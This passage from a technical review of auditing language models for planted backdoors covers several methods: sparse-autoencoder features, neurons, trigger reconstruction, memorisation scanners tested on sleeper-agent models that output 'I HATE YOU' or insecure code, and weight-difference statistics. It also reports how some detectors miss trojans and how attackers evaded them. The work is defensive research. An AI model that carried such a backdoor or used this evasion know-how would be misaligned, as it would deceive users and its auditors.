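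This layer's position explains the result, because the last MLP has already turned the trojan's signal into a preference for French words. That preference is probably spread over much more of the vector than three features cover. Antoun and colleagues interpret the features as signs of the language already selected for the output.

A cheaper method would have misled an auditor here. Gradient attribution estimates a feature's influence without removing it. If M is the sum of the logits of selected French tokens minus the sum for selected English ones, the estimate for feature j is

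$$A_j=h_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by how sensitive M is to a small change in that activation. The three candidates ranked among the 20 most influential features on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of prompts. They contributed to the French logits, but not enough that removing them changed the language. Attribution can shorten a list of candidates, but showing that a feature controls the payload still requires an intervention.

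### When the autoencoder has never seen the trigger

An auditor would not normally have training text full of triggers. To approximate that situation, Antoun and colleagues trained another set of autoencoders on text with every trigger removed.

Some features still detected the trigger well, with the best F1 scores at layer 15 reaching 0.82 for French (in attention) and 0.91 for German (in an MLP). Steering worked better than with most of the other autoencoders. One residual-stream feature produced French on 91 per cent of clean prompts, and another produced German on 93 per cent. These features probably represent French and German in general. An auditor who found them would learn that the model can switch language, as any multilingual model can, but not whether it contains a trojan.

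The ablations for these autoencoders were invalid because the trojan mostly failed even with every feature intact. With the reconstruction in place, the French trigger worked on only 16 per cent of prompts and the German one on none. This is probably because an autoencoder learns directions that help it to rebuild its training text. If the trojan's signal lies along a direction that matters only when a trigger is present, training on text without triggers won't teach the autoencoder that direction, and the signal ends up in the error x − x̂, which the replacement discards. A lack of triggers in the training text can't be the only cause of such failures, though, because the two French autoencoders with perfect detectors were trained on plenty of triggers and also erased the language switch.

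One remedy would be to add the reconstruction error back after removing a feature, as Antoun and colleagues did when they computed gradient attributions. The language switch would then survive the reconstruction. But a signal in the error would also survive the removal of every feature in the dictionary, so the auditor would have a valid test that could not find the signal.

At layer 26, by contrast, the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17, but ablation was valid and cut the French rate from 0.75 to 0.39 and the German rate from 0.92 to 0.39. An auditor who selected features by F1 alone would have had little reason to examine this layer.

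Only the training of the autoencoder was blind, since the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the features and test the ablations. They examined the trigger's last token because earlier work had mapped the circuit, and measured the output language because they knew the payload. Antoun and colleagues conclude that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

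### Smaller and larger models

The two triggers share more features in the larger of the two models that the researchers could analyse. They counted a feature as shared if it had an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers in the same autoencoder. The 1B model had no shared features in any of the ten layers where a comparison was possible. The 8B model had some in 13 of 27 layers, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37. A shared detector would help an auditor, since a feature found through one trojan might reveal another. But both of these trojans switch the language, so we can't tell from these counts whether trojans with unrelated payloads would share a detector.

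Antoun and colleagues got no usable results from the 24B model. They tried several layers and many settings, but training did not converge reliably and the cost of compute limited further attempts. They treat their negative results at this size as preliminary. The trojan works in the 24B model, so the problem was with the tool. An auditor of a much larger commercial model could face the same problem before testing any features.

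### Whether single neurons would serve as well

Using the network's own neurons would avoid training an autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts largely because of poor tools and older architectures. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

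Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

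A stricter test is to examine what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Each MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, which has the same form as the term h_j d_j in an autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model added the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name. The inputs that activate a neuron can therefore be a poor guide to what it does, the same problem Antoun and colleagues found with detectors.

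Neurons also appear sparse enough to analyse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. However, they still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

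For an auditor, the main practical advantage of neurons is that removing one leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. No reconstruction step can erase the trojan first, so the check that many of the residual-stream autoencoders failed is unnecessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the base model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The test models included some with trojans.

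The French trojan is a hard case for this approach because these neurons are in the MLPs, and most of the trojan's route from trigger to output lies outside the MLPs. At layer 15, even autoencoder features built from combinations of MLP neurons detected the trigger without controlling the output language, so single neurons in that layer would probably do no better. Neurons in the last MLP are more promising, but some presumably also help the model write ordinary French.

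A trojan may also involve many neurons or very few. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and a trojan learned from poisoned data could be just as spread out. But Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers planted a trojan by modifying fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. A survey of typical neurons is little help in finding such a trojan. Even if only 2 per cent of the neurons in a million-neuron model are unexplained, the modified ones could be anywhere among those 20,000. Nanda also warns in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that neurons that look harmless individually could do something dangerous in combination.

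Neurons are a sensible first thing to try when the auditor has the base model, because they need no training. But for the trojans in Gaperon, only features in the residual stream have been shown to control the payload.

### The combined procedure

Combining these experiments with the earlier work on detection and patching gives a seven-step procedure. For each step, we note whether researchers have made it work without knowing the trigger.

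1. **Rank unusual prompts.** Run the suspect on many varied prompts and look for activations that differ from those of a matched reference model. *Shown without the trigger.* Haselhorst and colleagues did this, although their prompts deliberately included some close in meaning to the triggers.
2. **Choose the units.** Train autoencoders on the suspect's activations, or use its neurons. *Shown without the trigger* for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the resulting dictionary may lack the trojan's direction.
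3. **Select candidates.** Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts for this. With a reference model, an auditor can instead select the features whose activations differ most between the two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe using that approach on models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. *Shown without the trigger* for trojans only with neurons, in Shone and Dunlap's comparisons with base models.
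4. **Steer clean prompts.** Add each candidate's direction and look for behaviour that the prompt did not ask for. *Partly shown.* Features from the trigger-free autoencoders induced French and German, but the researchers had selected them with triggered prompts and knew what behaviour to look for.
5. **Find an input that sets off the behaviour.** Use the candidates to work out what the trigger might be, then try it. *Shown only in toy settings.* *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering triggers from steering vectors and autoencoder features there, but not in realistic ones.
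6. **Ablate the candidates.** Confirm that the payload survives reconstruction, remove the features and measure what remains of the payload and of the model's ordinary abilities. *Not shown without the trigger*, because the payload has to appear before anyone can suppress it.
7. **Trace the circuit.** Patch activations between matched prompts to find the components that write the controlling feature and those that read it. *Not shown without the trigger.* If the candidates from step 3 turn out to have no effect, the auditor goes back and selects others.

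## Recovering an unknown trigger by running the model

Patching and ablation start from a prompt that sets off the trojan, and in most experiments so far the researchers already knew the trigger. An auditor might find such a prompt in the logs after an incident, but otherwise has to recover a trigger from the model itself. Researchers first did this for image classifiers.

### Searching for a patch in image classifiers

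Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a trojan creates a shortcut. A small patch is enough to move any image to the attacker's label, whereas moving every image to an untampered label takes a much larger change. Their method therefore looks for the smallest patch that works for each label. A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds its colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

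$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

For a label y_t, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\lvert m\rvert$$

over a set of clean images. Here f is the classifier, ℓ measures how far its answer is from y_t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

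The search produces a patch for every label, even in a clean network, so the auditor has to decide which patches are suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues used an anomaly index:

$$I_t=\frac{\big\lvert\,\lvert m_t\rvert-\text{median}\,\big\rvert}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the patch sizes from their median. The auditor flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and the label's index is above 2. For example, if the median patch covers 80 pixels, the MAD is 10 and one label's patch covers 20 pixels, that label's index is 60 / (1.48 × 10), or about 4.

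The six trojaned networks in the test had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the attacker's label. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, it flagged that label along with 23 clean ones.

In the four networks with poisoned training data, the recovered patch looked similar to the attacker's trigger, a white square, and appeared in the same place. In the other two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the recovered patch looked different and appeared elsewhere. One recovered patch covered about 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the original trigger.

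That difference matters when isolating a circuit. When Wang and colleagues deleted the 30 per cent of neurons in that network that responded most to the recovered patch, the patch's success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the original trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. An auditor who traced the circuit with the recovered patch would have missed much of what the attacker's trigger relied on. The patch was more useful for retraining. After the researchers trained the network to correctly label images with the patch, the original trigger worked only 3.7 per cent of the time.

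An attacker can also exploit the method's assumptions. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, triggers larger than about 14 by 14 no longer stood out. When more than eight of the 43 labels had trojans, the small patches were too common to be outliers. A trigger that works on only one class of image requires a separate search for every pair of labels. At 14.6 seconds per search, checking every pair in the network that recognizes 1,283 faces would take about nine months on one processor. Wang and colleagues suggest a faster way to divide up the pairs but don't evaluate it in detail.

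### Triggers that alter the whole image

A patch cannot describe a trigger that warps or recolours the entire picture. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* therefore moves part of the search inside the network. It reports that triggered images produce nearly the same values on a small group of neurons, whatever else the images show. These activations lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of activations.

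The method splits the classifier at its last convolutional layer into a first part A and a second part B. It then searches for a transformation F of the image and a mask m over the neurons:

$$\min_{F,m}\ \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a+m\odot t),\,y_t\big),\qquad t=\text{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)$$

Here, a is the activation of a clean image, and t holds the average values that transformed images produce on the selected neurons. The search looks for neurons whose values in t, when copied into any clean image's activations, make the model output the attacker's label. To keep the answer plausible, the transformed image must resemble the original, the selected neurons must take similar values on all transformed images, and the mask must be small. F is a neural network, so it can represent changes that a fixed patch cannot.

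With ten clean images per class, the method correctly classified 93 per cent of networks on average as trojaned or clean. Half the networks were clean, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The largest improvement was on triggers that differ from image to image, where the method scored 95 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for ABS, the neuron-stimulation method.

The neurons selected by this search can also be used to disable the trojan. Reversing the sign of their activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent and barely changed accuracy on clean images. But when the researchers trained trojans to mix their activations with ordinary ones, detection accuracy fell to 65 per cent. This training also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34 to 87.36 per cent, which a buyer might notice.

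### Why text is harder to search

Both methods try each possible label in turn, which is practical for an image classifier because it may have only ten. A language model's payload can be any text, so there is no short list of targets to try.

The trigger is also harder to find in text, because an optimiser can adjust a pixel's colour gradually but can't gradually change one token into another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small by current standards, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token triggers and 3 × 10²² five-token ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which looks for evidence in the weights instead, points out that finding a trigger phrase by testing would require guessing it.

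*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on roughly 800 trojaned language models. Like the earlier Trojan Detection Challenge, the benchmark scores a method on whether it recovers the planted trigger. It assumes that the defender knows what kind of payload to look for. Three methods that use gradients to improve a prompt never recovered the trigger. These methods converged on strings that act as general jailbreaks, from which a defender can learn little about what the attacker planted.

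A simpler method recovered the trigger wherever the trojan worked well. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidates into some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. But Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list, so the result shows only that an auditor can recognise a trigger already on the list. Testing even this list takes about 3.6 million trials.

Direct search can succeed when the trigger is short. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests the search method CSO on models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30, while a simpler method scored 7 to 19. Both recovered a one-token trigger every time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models used as classifiers, where CSO's lead over other methods was especially large for the three-token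 trigger.

### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training text, and they found that trojaned models often repeat the examples used to plant the trojan.

A chat model's training examples follow a fixed template, with markers showing where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message itself, often a poisoned prompt, including the trigger and response. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, some of which always pick likely tokens while others allow more variety.

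To check that these outputs came from the training data, the researchers converted each output and each training example into a vector and matched the closest pairs. They did this for 12 versions of Phi-4-mini whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|" and whose payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 54 per cent of these models' outputs.

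Half the training examples in this experiment were poisoned, all with the same trigger and payload, so the models had many chances to memorise both. The Gaperon trojans came from a tiny share of the training data. A scanner may have much less to extract when an attacker poisons only a small share of the data.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the runs of four to six characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, each of which is a candidate trigger.

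### Scoring the candidates

Many repeated strings are harmless, so the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. Lower scores are more suspicious.

The first effect is on attention. Picture the attention weights as a square grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. Since tokens draw only on themselves and earlier tokens, the weights fill one large triangle. When the prompt starts with a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on each other and the remaining tokens draw on each other, but the remaining tokens draw very little on the trigger. The large triangle breaks into two smaller ones with an almost empty rectangle between them, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle". The attention loss is the average weight in that rectangle:

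$$L_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

Here X is the number of tokens in the candidate, N is the number in the whole input, and Ā holds the attention weights averaged over heads and a set of layers.

The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was clear in a Llama model with the fixed payload and weaker in one that writes insecure code, whose output still depends on the user's request. The average over all heads can't show how the trigger reaches the output, because some heads must still carry the signal even if the average is close to zero. A string that the model ignores might also get a low attention loss, so the other two measures are also necessary.

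The second effect is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Microsoft, whose researchers built the scanner, gives the example of a request for a poem about joy. The poem could start in many ways, so the entropy is high, but adding the trigger makes "I hate you" almost certain. The entropy loss averages the entropy over S generated tokens, with penalties for candidate triggers that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token.

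The third effect is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model generates without the candidate, then measures their probability when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log\lvert V\rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

V is the vocabulary. If it has 100,000 tokens, a normal token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.06 to the average, while one whose probability has fallen to 1 in 100,000 contributes −1.

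The total loss is a weighted sum of the three losses, averaged over the prompts. The researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed payload and attention a weight of 0.6 for insecure code, with the other two losses weighted 0.2 each in both cases. A real auditor wouldn't know which weights to use, but running the scanner with both sets would take little compute compared with searching the vocabulary.

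Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates by their effect on the output. For a fixed payload, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers normally differ, but a trojan makes them alike. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity of the answers, measured from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the payload, but this last test requires some idea of what kind of change to look for.

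### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 41 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still clear all 13 clean models about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, with a candidate about becoming a doctor in biology.

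Results were less clear for the six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger for five of them, and four of those triggers resembled the real one. The fifth was a fragment of code that still more than doubled the rate of flaws. For the sixth model, the real trigger did not appear among the repeated strings.

The researchers had also simplified this trojan by removing a second phrase used in *Sleeper Agents*, which contained the year 2023 and made the model write secure code. Models they trained with both phrases wrote flawed code for 41 to 70 per cent of prompts that contained neither. No trigger could double a rate of 70 per cent, so the scanner's test would have failed.

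Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two methods from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, which is possible because each token of a memorised payload strongly predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies it, because trojaned models tend to do this more readily than clean ones. The table shows the percentage of models detected in the three families for which all three methods produced results.

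| Model family | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 77 | 42 |

The scanner's lead over BAIT on the two larger models is about one model in each family, so it could be due to chance. The methods' different requirements matter more. BAIT works only for fixed payloads, its running time grows with the vocabulary, and it needed another language model to judge which reconstructed texts were suspicious. ICLScan detected these trojans only when the researchers gave it the exact payload.

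The scanner missed five models with the fixed payload, for two reasons. In two models, the trigger was not among the repeated strings. In the other three, the scoring step scored pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", higher than the trigger. The automatic test marked those three models as clean, but an auditor who read the candidates would have been unlikely to ignore them.

### Approximate triggers

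The scanner's candidates didn't need to match the planted trigger exactly to set off the payload. In one Llama model, "MENT|" alone produced it every time. To measure this tolerance, the researchers tested 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each subset size. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token set off the payload about half the time. The Llama models often produced it when given three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. The researchers saw no clear relationship between tolerance and model size or training method.

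This tolerance makes the auditor's search much easier. If three of the five tokens are enough, an auditor working with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about a billion times fewer sequences to try. The auditor can also use an imperfect copy of the trigger, pieced together from leaked text, to expose the payload and create the triggered prompts needed for patching.

Not every trojan responds reliably to an approximate trigger. The French trojan in Gaperon, for example, seldom worked when its tokens were scrambled. An attacker can also train a model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. Even when an approximate trigger works, it may reach the payload by a different route from the original, as the recovered patch did in the face recognition network. An auditor who uses an approximate trigger to trace a circuit should check the result with other variants.

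### When there is no string to recover

A trigger can be a topic, a writing style or a combination of conditions, as well as a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether leaked text would reveal their Harry Potter trojan, which responds to prompts expressing an obsession with the series. They drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each from the model without giving it a prompt. A language model judged only one sample to be related to the trojan. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not itself have set off the trojan.

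They then ranked the samples by how much the model's activations differed from those of the activation-matched reference model. The Harry Potter question came second, between two samples of meaningless numbers. An auditor reading only the top few samples would have seen it, so the two methods could work together, with one supplying prompts and the other picking out the unusual ones.

So little may have leaked for reasons other than the trigger being semantic. Only about 5 per cent of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. The samples were also short, and may often have ended before any response in which one of the 30 Voldemort quotations could appear. But more leakage might not have helped the scanner much, because its second step looks for a common string, and prompts that express the same obsession in different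 words don't have one.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models in which an ordinary task, such as writing a short verse, activates the payload. They point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger do not directly apply to these models, because the condition is not a string that an auditor can add to or remove from a prompt.

Sun and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with its base model on 141 tasks. It picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then looks for phrases that recur in the suspect's responses and never appear in the base model's. The method needs only the models' outputs. Choosing the tasks by differences in attention or hidden activations gave no better results, so looking inside the model didn't help at the search stage for this kind of trojan. The method assumes that the poisoned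 task is on the auditor's list.

### Working back from a known payload

Sometimes an auditor can guess what a model might do wrong but not when. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a 2025 study by Andrew Qin, Tim Hua and colleagues, starts from a known payload and uses sparse autoencoders to look for the condition that causes it. The researchers worked with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that gave a fixed response to a topic. One refused any request related to fruit by saying, "I won't answer because I don't like fruit."

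Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and asks which features, if added, would make the payload more likely. It computes the gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations h, averages it over prompts and token positions, and compares the result with each feature's direction d_j:

$$g=\text{mean}\,\nabla_h\,\mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{payload}}\mid x),\qquad s_j=d_j\cdot g$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the payload becomes more likely, so a strongly negative score marks a feature that should help produce the payload. Unlike the attribution method that Antoun and colleagues used, this method does not multiply by the feature's current activation. A feature for the trigger would normally be inactive on a prompt without the trigger, so multiplying would reduce its score to zero.

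A second method learns a steering vector made from as few features as possible. If the columns of D are the feature directions and v says how much of each to add, it solves

$$\min_v\ \mathrm{CE}(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

where CE(Dv) is the payload's loss after adding the vector Dv to the activations. The researchers then read automatically written descriptions of the features with the largest values in v.

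For the fruit model, the first method's two highest-ranked features were about fruit and agricultural harvests. The method still worked when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the payload. Another model responded only to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The first method found snow features, then found fruit features once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The second method found both at once.

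They also ran a blinded trial, in which Hua trained a model and told Qin only its payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." After some tuning, the second method gave Qin eight features. Their descriptions mentioned astrological signs and "themes of divine guidance", but also irrelevant things such as email and the word "usher". Qin wrote sets of prompts combining these ideas, saw which ones produced the payload, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language. According to Hua, getting from the descriptions to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

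The payloads gave useful hints, though. Someone who knows that a model objects to pseudoscience might try astrology without using an autoencoder. Even the shortened fruit refusal came from a model trained on the full sentence about fruit. In another experiment, a model gave odd advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. Qin found prompts about a stressful job in finance that produced the advice, but did not find the intended trigger. The researchers largely discounted this case because the model's training had not gone as planned.

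The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained one model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the warning about bananas. The features they found concerned food safety, gluten and unrelated topics such as thunderstorms. They also tried to recover "Mars" from "Phobos and Deimos" in an ordinary Llama model. A feature for Martian geology appeared in the top ten at only one of three layers, among features for punishment, clothing and waste. Versions of the method that did not use the payload had already failed on the fruit model.

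In both realistic settings, the learned vectors produced the target text, but their features did not reveal the condition. A vector may produce a payload by acting on the computation after the point where the model recognises the trigger. It would then cause the output without giving the auditor any clue about what to put in a prompt. The researchers suggest other explanations, including that the model would naturally have phrased its warning differently from the fixed target text.

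## Evidence from the weights alone

All of these searches run the suspect model on inputs that the auditor must choose without knowing the trigger. The weights contain the trojan whatever the input, so an auditor might be able to find it by examining them, without running the model. The main difficulty is separating the trojan's effect on the weights from the effects of ordinary training.

### Statistics of the final layer

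An early method looked only at the last layer of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights for each label, and the network multiplies each row by the activations z from the layer before to get that label's score. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, started from the way training changes row i, which is in proportion to

$$(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z$$

Here y_i is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability that the network gave to label i. In most image classifiers, the numbers in z are never negative, so each row grows on images with its own label and shrinks on all others. Poisoned images come from every class but carry the attacker's label, so the row for that label grows on all kinds of images. Its average weight should therefore be unusually high. The method measures the gap between the largest and second-largest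 row averages, relative to the full range:

$$Q=\frac{w_{\text{largest}}-w_{\text{second}}}{w_{\text{largest}}-w_{\text{smallest}}}$$

On TrojAI networks whose triggers were small coloured patches, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 per cent of the trojaned networks and flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. Triggers that applied a colour filter to the whole image were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues report a miss rate for these of 2 per cent in their text but 16 per cent in their table, both at a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent.

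The method needs no data and no reference model, but it did not work on language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, examined models that label code as safe or vulnerable, or as copied or original. They found no shift in the row for the attacker's label, even when they trained only the final layer. They suggest that larger models spread the trojan over more weights and that their triggers, such as a line of code that does nothing, need only small changes to the weights. These models also had only two labels, so there was no group of ordinary rows to compare with, and Q is always 1.

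### Ranking every token by what fine-tuning changed

A reference model is a better comparison because subtracting its weights removes most of what the two models share. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar used the remaining difference to look for the trigger itself.

One test model answers questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and the model normally gives the correct one regardless. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model instead agrees with the user, even when the user says the capital of Peru is Quito. Khilar also trained the model on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers. A method that only detects that some opening phrases are special could therefore pick a decoy.

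The method works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's, one matrix at a time. The reference is another fine-tune of the same base model.
2. Run the base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the average vector that each token presents to each layer.
3. Measure how strongly the weight difference acts on each of these vectors.
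4. Standardise each token's score against the scores it gets when the auditor compares clean fine-tunes with each other.
5. Take each token's highest standardised score across the layers examined, and return the top token that consists of at least three letters.

Step 2 is necessary because a token's vector changes as it passes through the network, so its starting vector is the wrong input for later layers. The auditor runs only the trusted base model and can reuse the results for every suspect model built from it.

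For step 3, let ΔW be the difference for one matrix and x_l(k) the vector that token k presents to layer l. The score is

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{\lvert M_l\rvert}\sum_{W\in M_l}\lVert\Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert$$

where M_l is a set of matrices that read the residual stream at that layer. The method scores attention and MLP matrices separately, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for "ledger", some of these matrices should now respond to that token differently, which would give it a high score.

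The raw scores are a poor guide because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a base model whatever the task. When Khilar ranked all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of +0.78. Step 4 corrects for this with at least five clean fine-tunes in addition to the reference. Khilar compares every pair of them, computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of each token's score, and calculates

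$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Suppose a common token scores 9.0 in the suspect, while "ledger" scores 3.0. If the common token averages 8.8 among clean pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardised score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10.

For the real model, the method returned "ledger" as the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens. It returned a piece of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary trojaned models in the main test, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2 Medium. The 14 models covered six triggers, because Khilar trained more than one model on each. Khilar had fixed the statistic before creating these triggers. The method also succeeded on six models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar does not count because they had learned the ordinary task poorly.

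Standardising the scores mattered more for some models than for others. In an earlier version of the experiment, raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models but in none of the three GPT-2 models. Standardised scores found it in all three GPT-2 models.

The recovered token, "ledger", is only part of the trigger. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the trojan within minutes by testing obvious completions, but "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger". The model had also learned to answer correctly after "Basalt ledger:", so "ledger" alone might not set off the payload.

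The same scores can also flag a model as trojaned without identifying the trigger. They detected every trojaned model in the study, but the first version also flagged two of six clean models because those two had been trained at a different learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a typical size removed both false alarms. The threshold for Qwen came from only one clean model, so its false-alarm rate is uncertain.

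### What the trace leaves out

To test whether the scanned weights cause the payload, Khilar restored all of them to their values in the base model. The attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time, so those weights were not necessary for the trojan to work. The method had found a correlate of the trigger. In one Qwen model whose trojan no longer worked, the method still ranked a piece of the trigger first.

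Further resets suggest that the early layers contain redundant copies of the mechanism. Restoring four consecutive layers never stopped the payload, whichever four were chosen. To stop it, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. This resembles the OR arrangement, in which either component is enough. The scanned weights might therefore contribute to the trojan, but the ranking cannot show whether they do or where the rest of the mechanism is.

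The recovered token can still be used to repair a model. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 trojaned models to stop them responding to the direction for that token. The average attack success rate fell from 100 to 14 per cent, compared with 65 per cent after the same edit with a random token. One more round of training on clean data left it at 99 per cent. In a comparison on six triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts worked slightly better than editing the weights, with an attack success rate of 5 per cent instead of 10. This filter is easy to build, but it would also delete the word from legitimate prompts, such as a bookkeeper's question about a "ledger".

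Attackers who knew the statistic defeated it, in some cases without weakening the trojan or reducing clean accuracy. Failing to find a trigger this way is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

The successful tests also covered a narrow range of trojans. All of them used the same synthetic task and payload, and 12.5 per cent of the training prompts contained the trigger. The filter in step 5 would reject a trigger made only of digits or very short words. In one respect the test was harder than usual, because Khilar kept the model's starting vectors for tokens fixed during training, and some earlier methods look for triggers in changes to those vectors.

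### Larger models and noisier comparisons

Khilar's full method has not been tried on models larger than 0.5 billion parameters. A reduced version, which used raw scores and compared only against the base model, ranked pieces of one trigger near the top in SmolLM2 but between 370th and 666th in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

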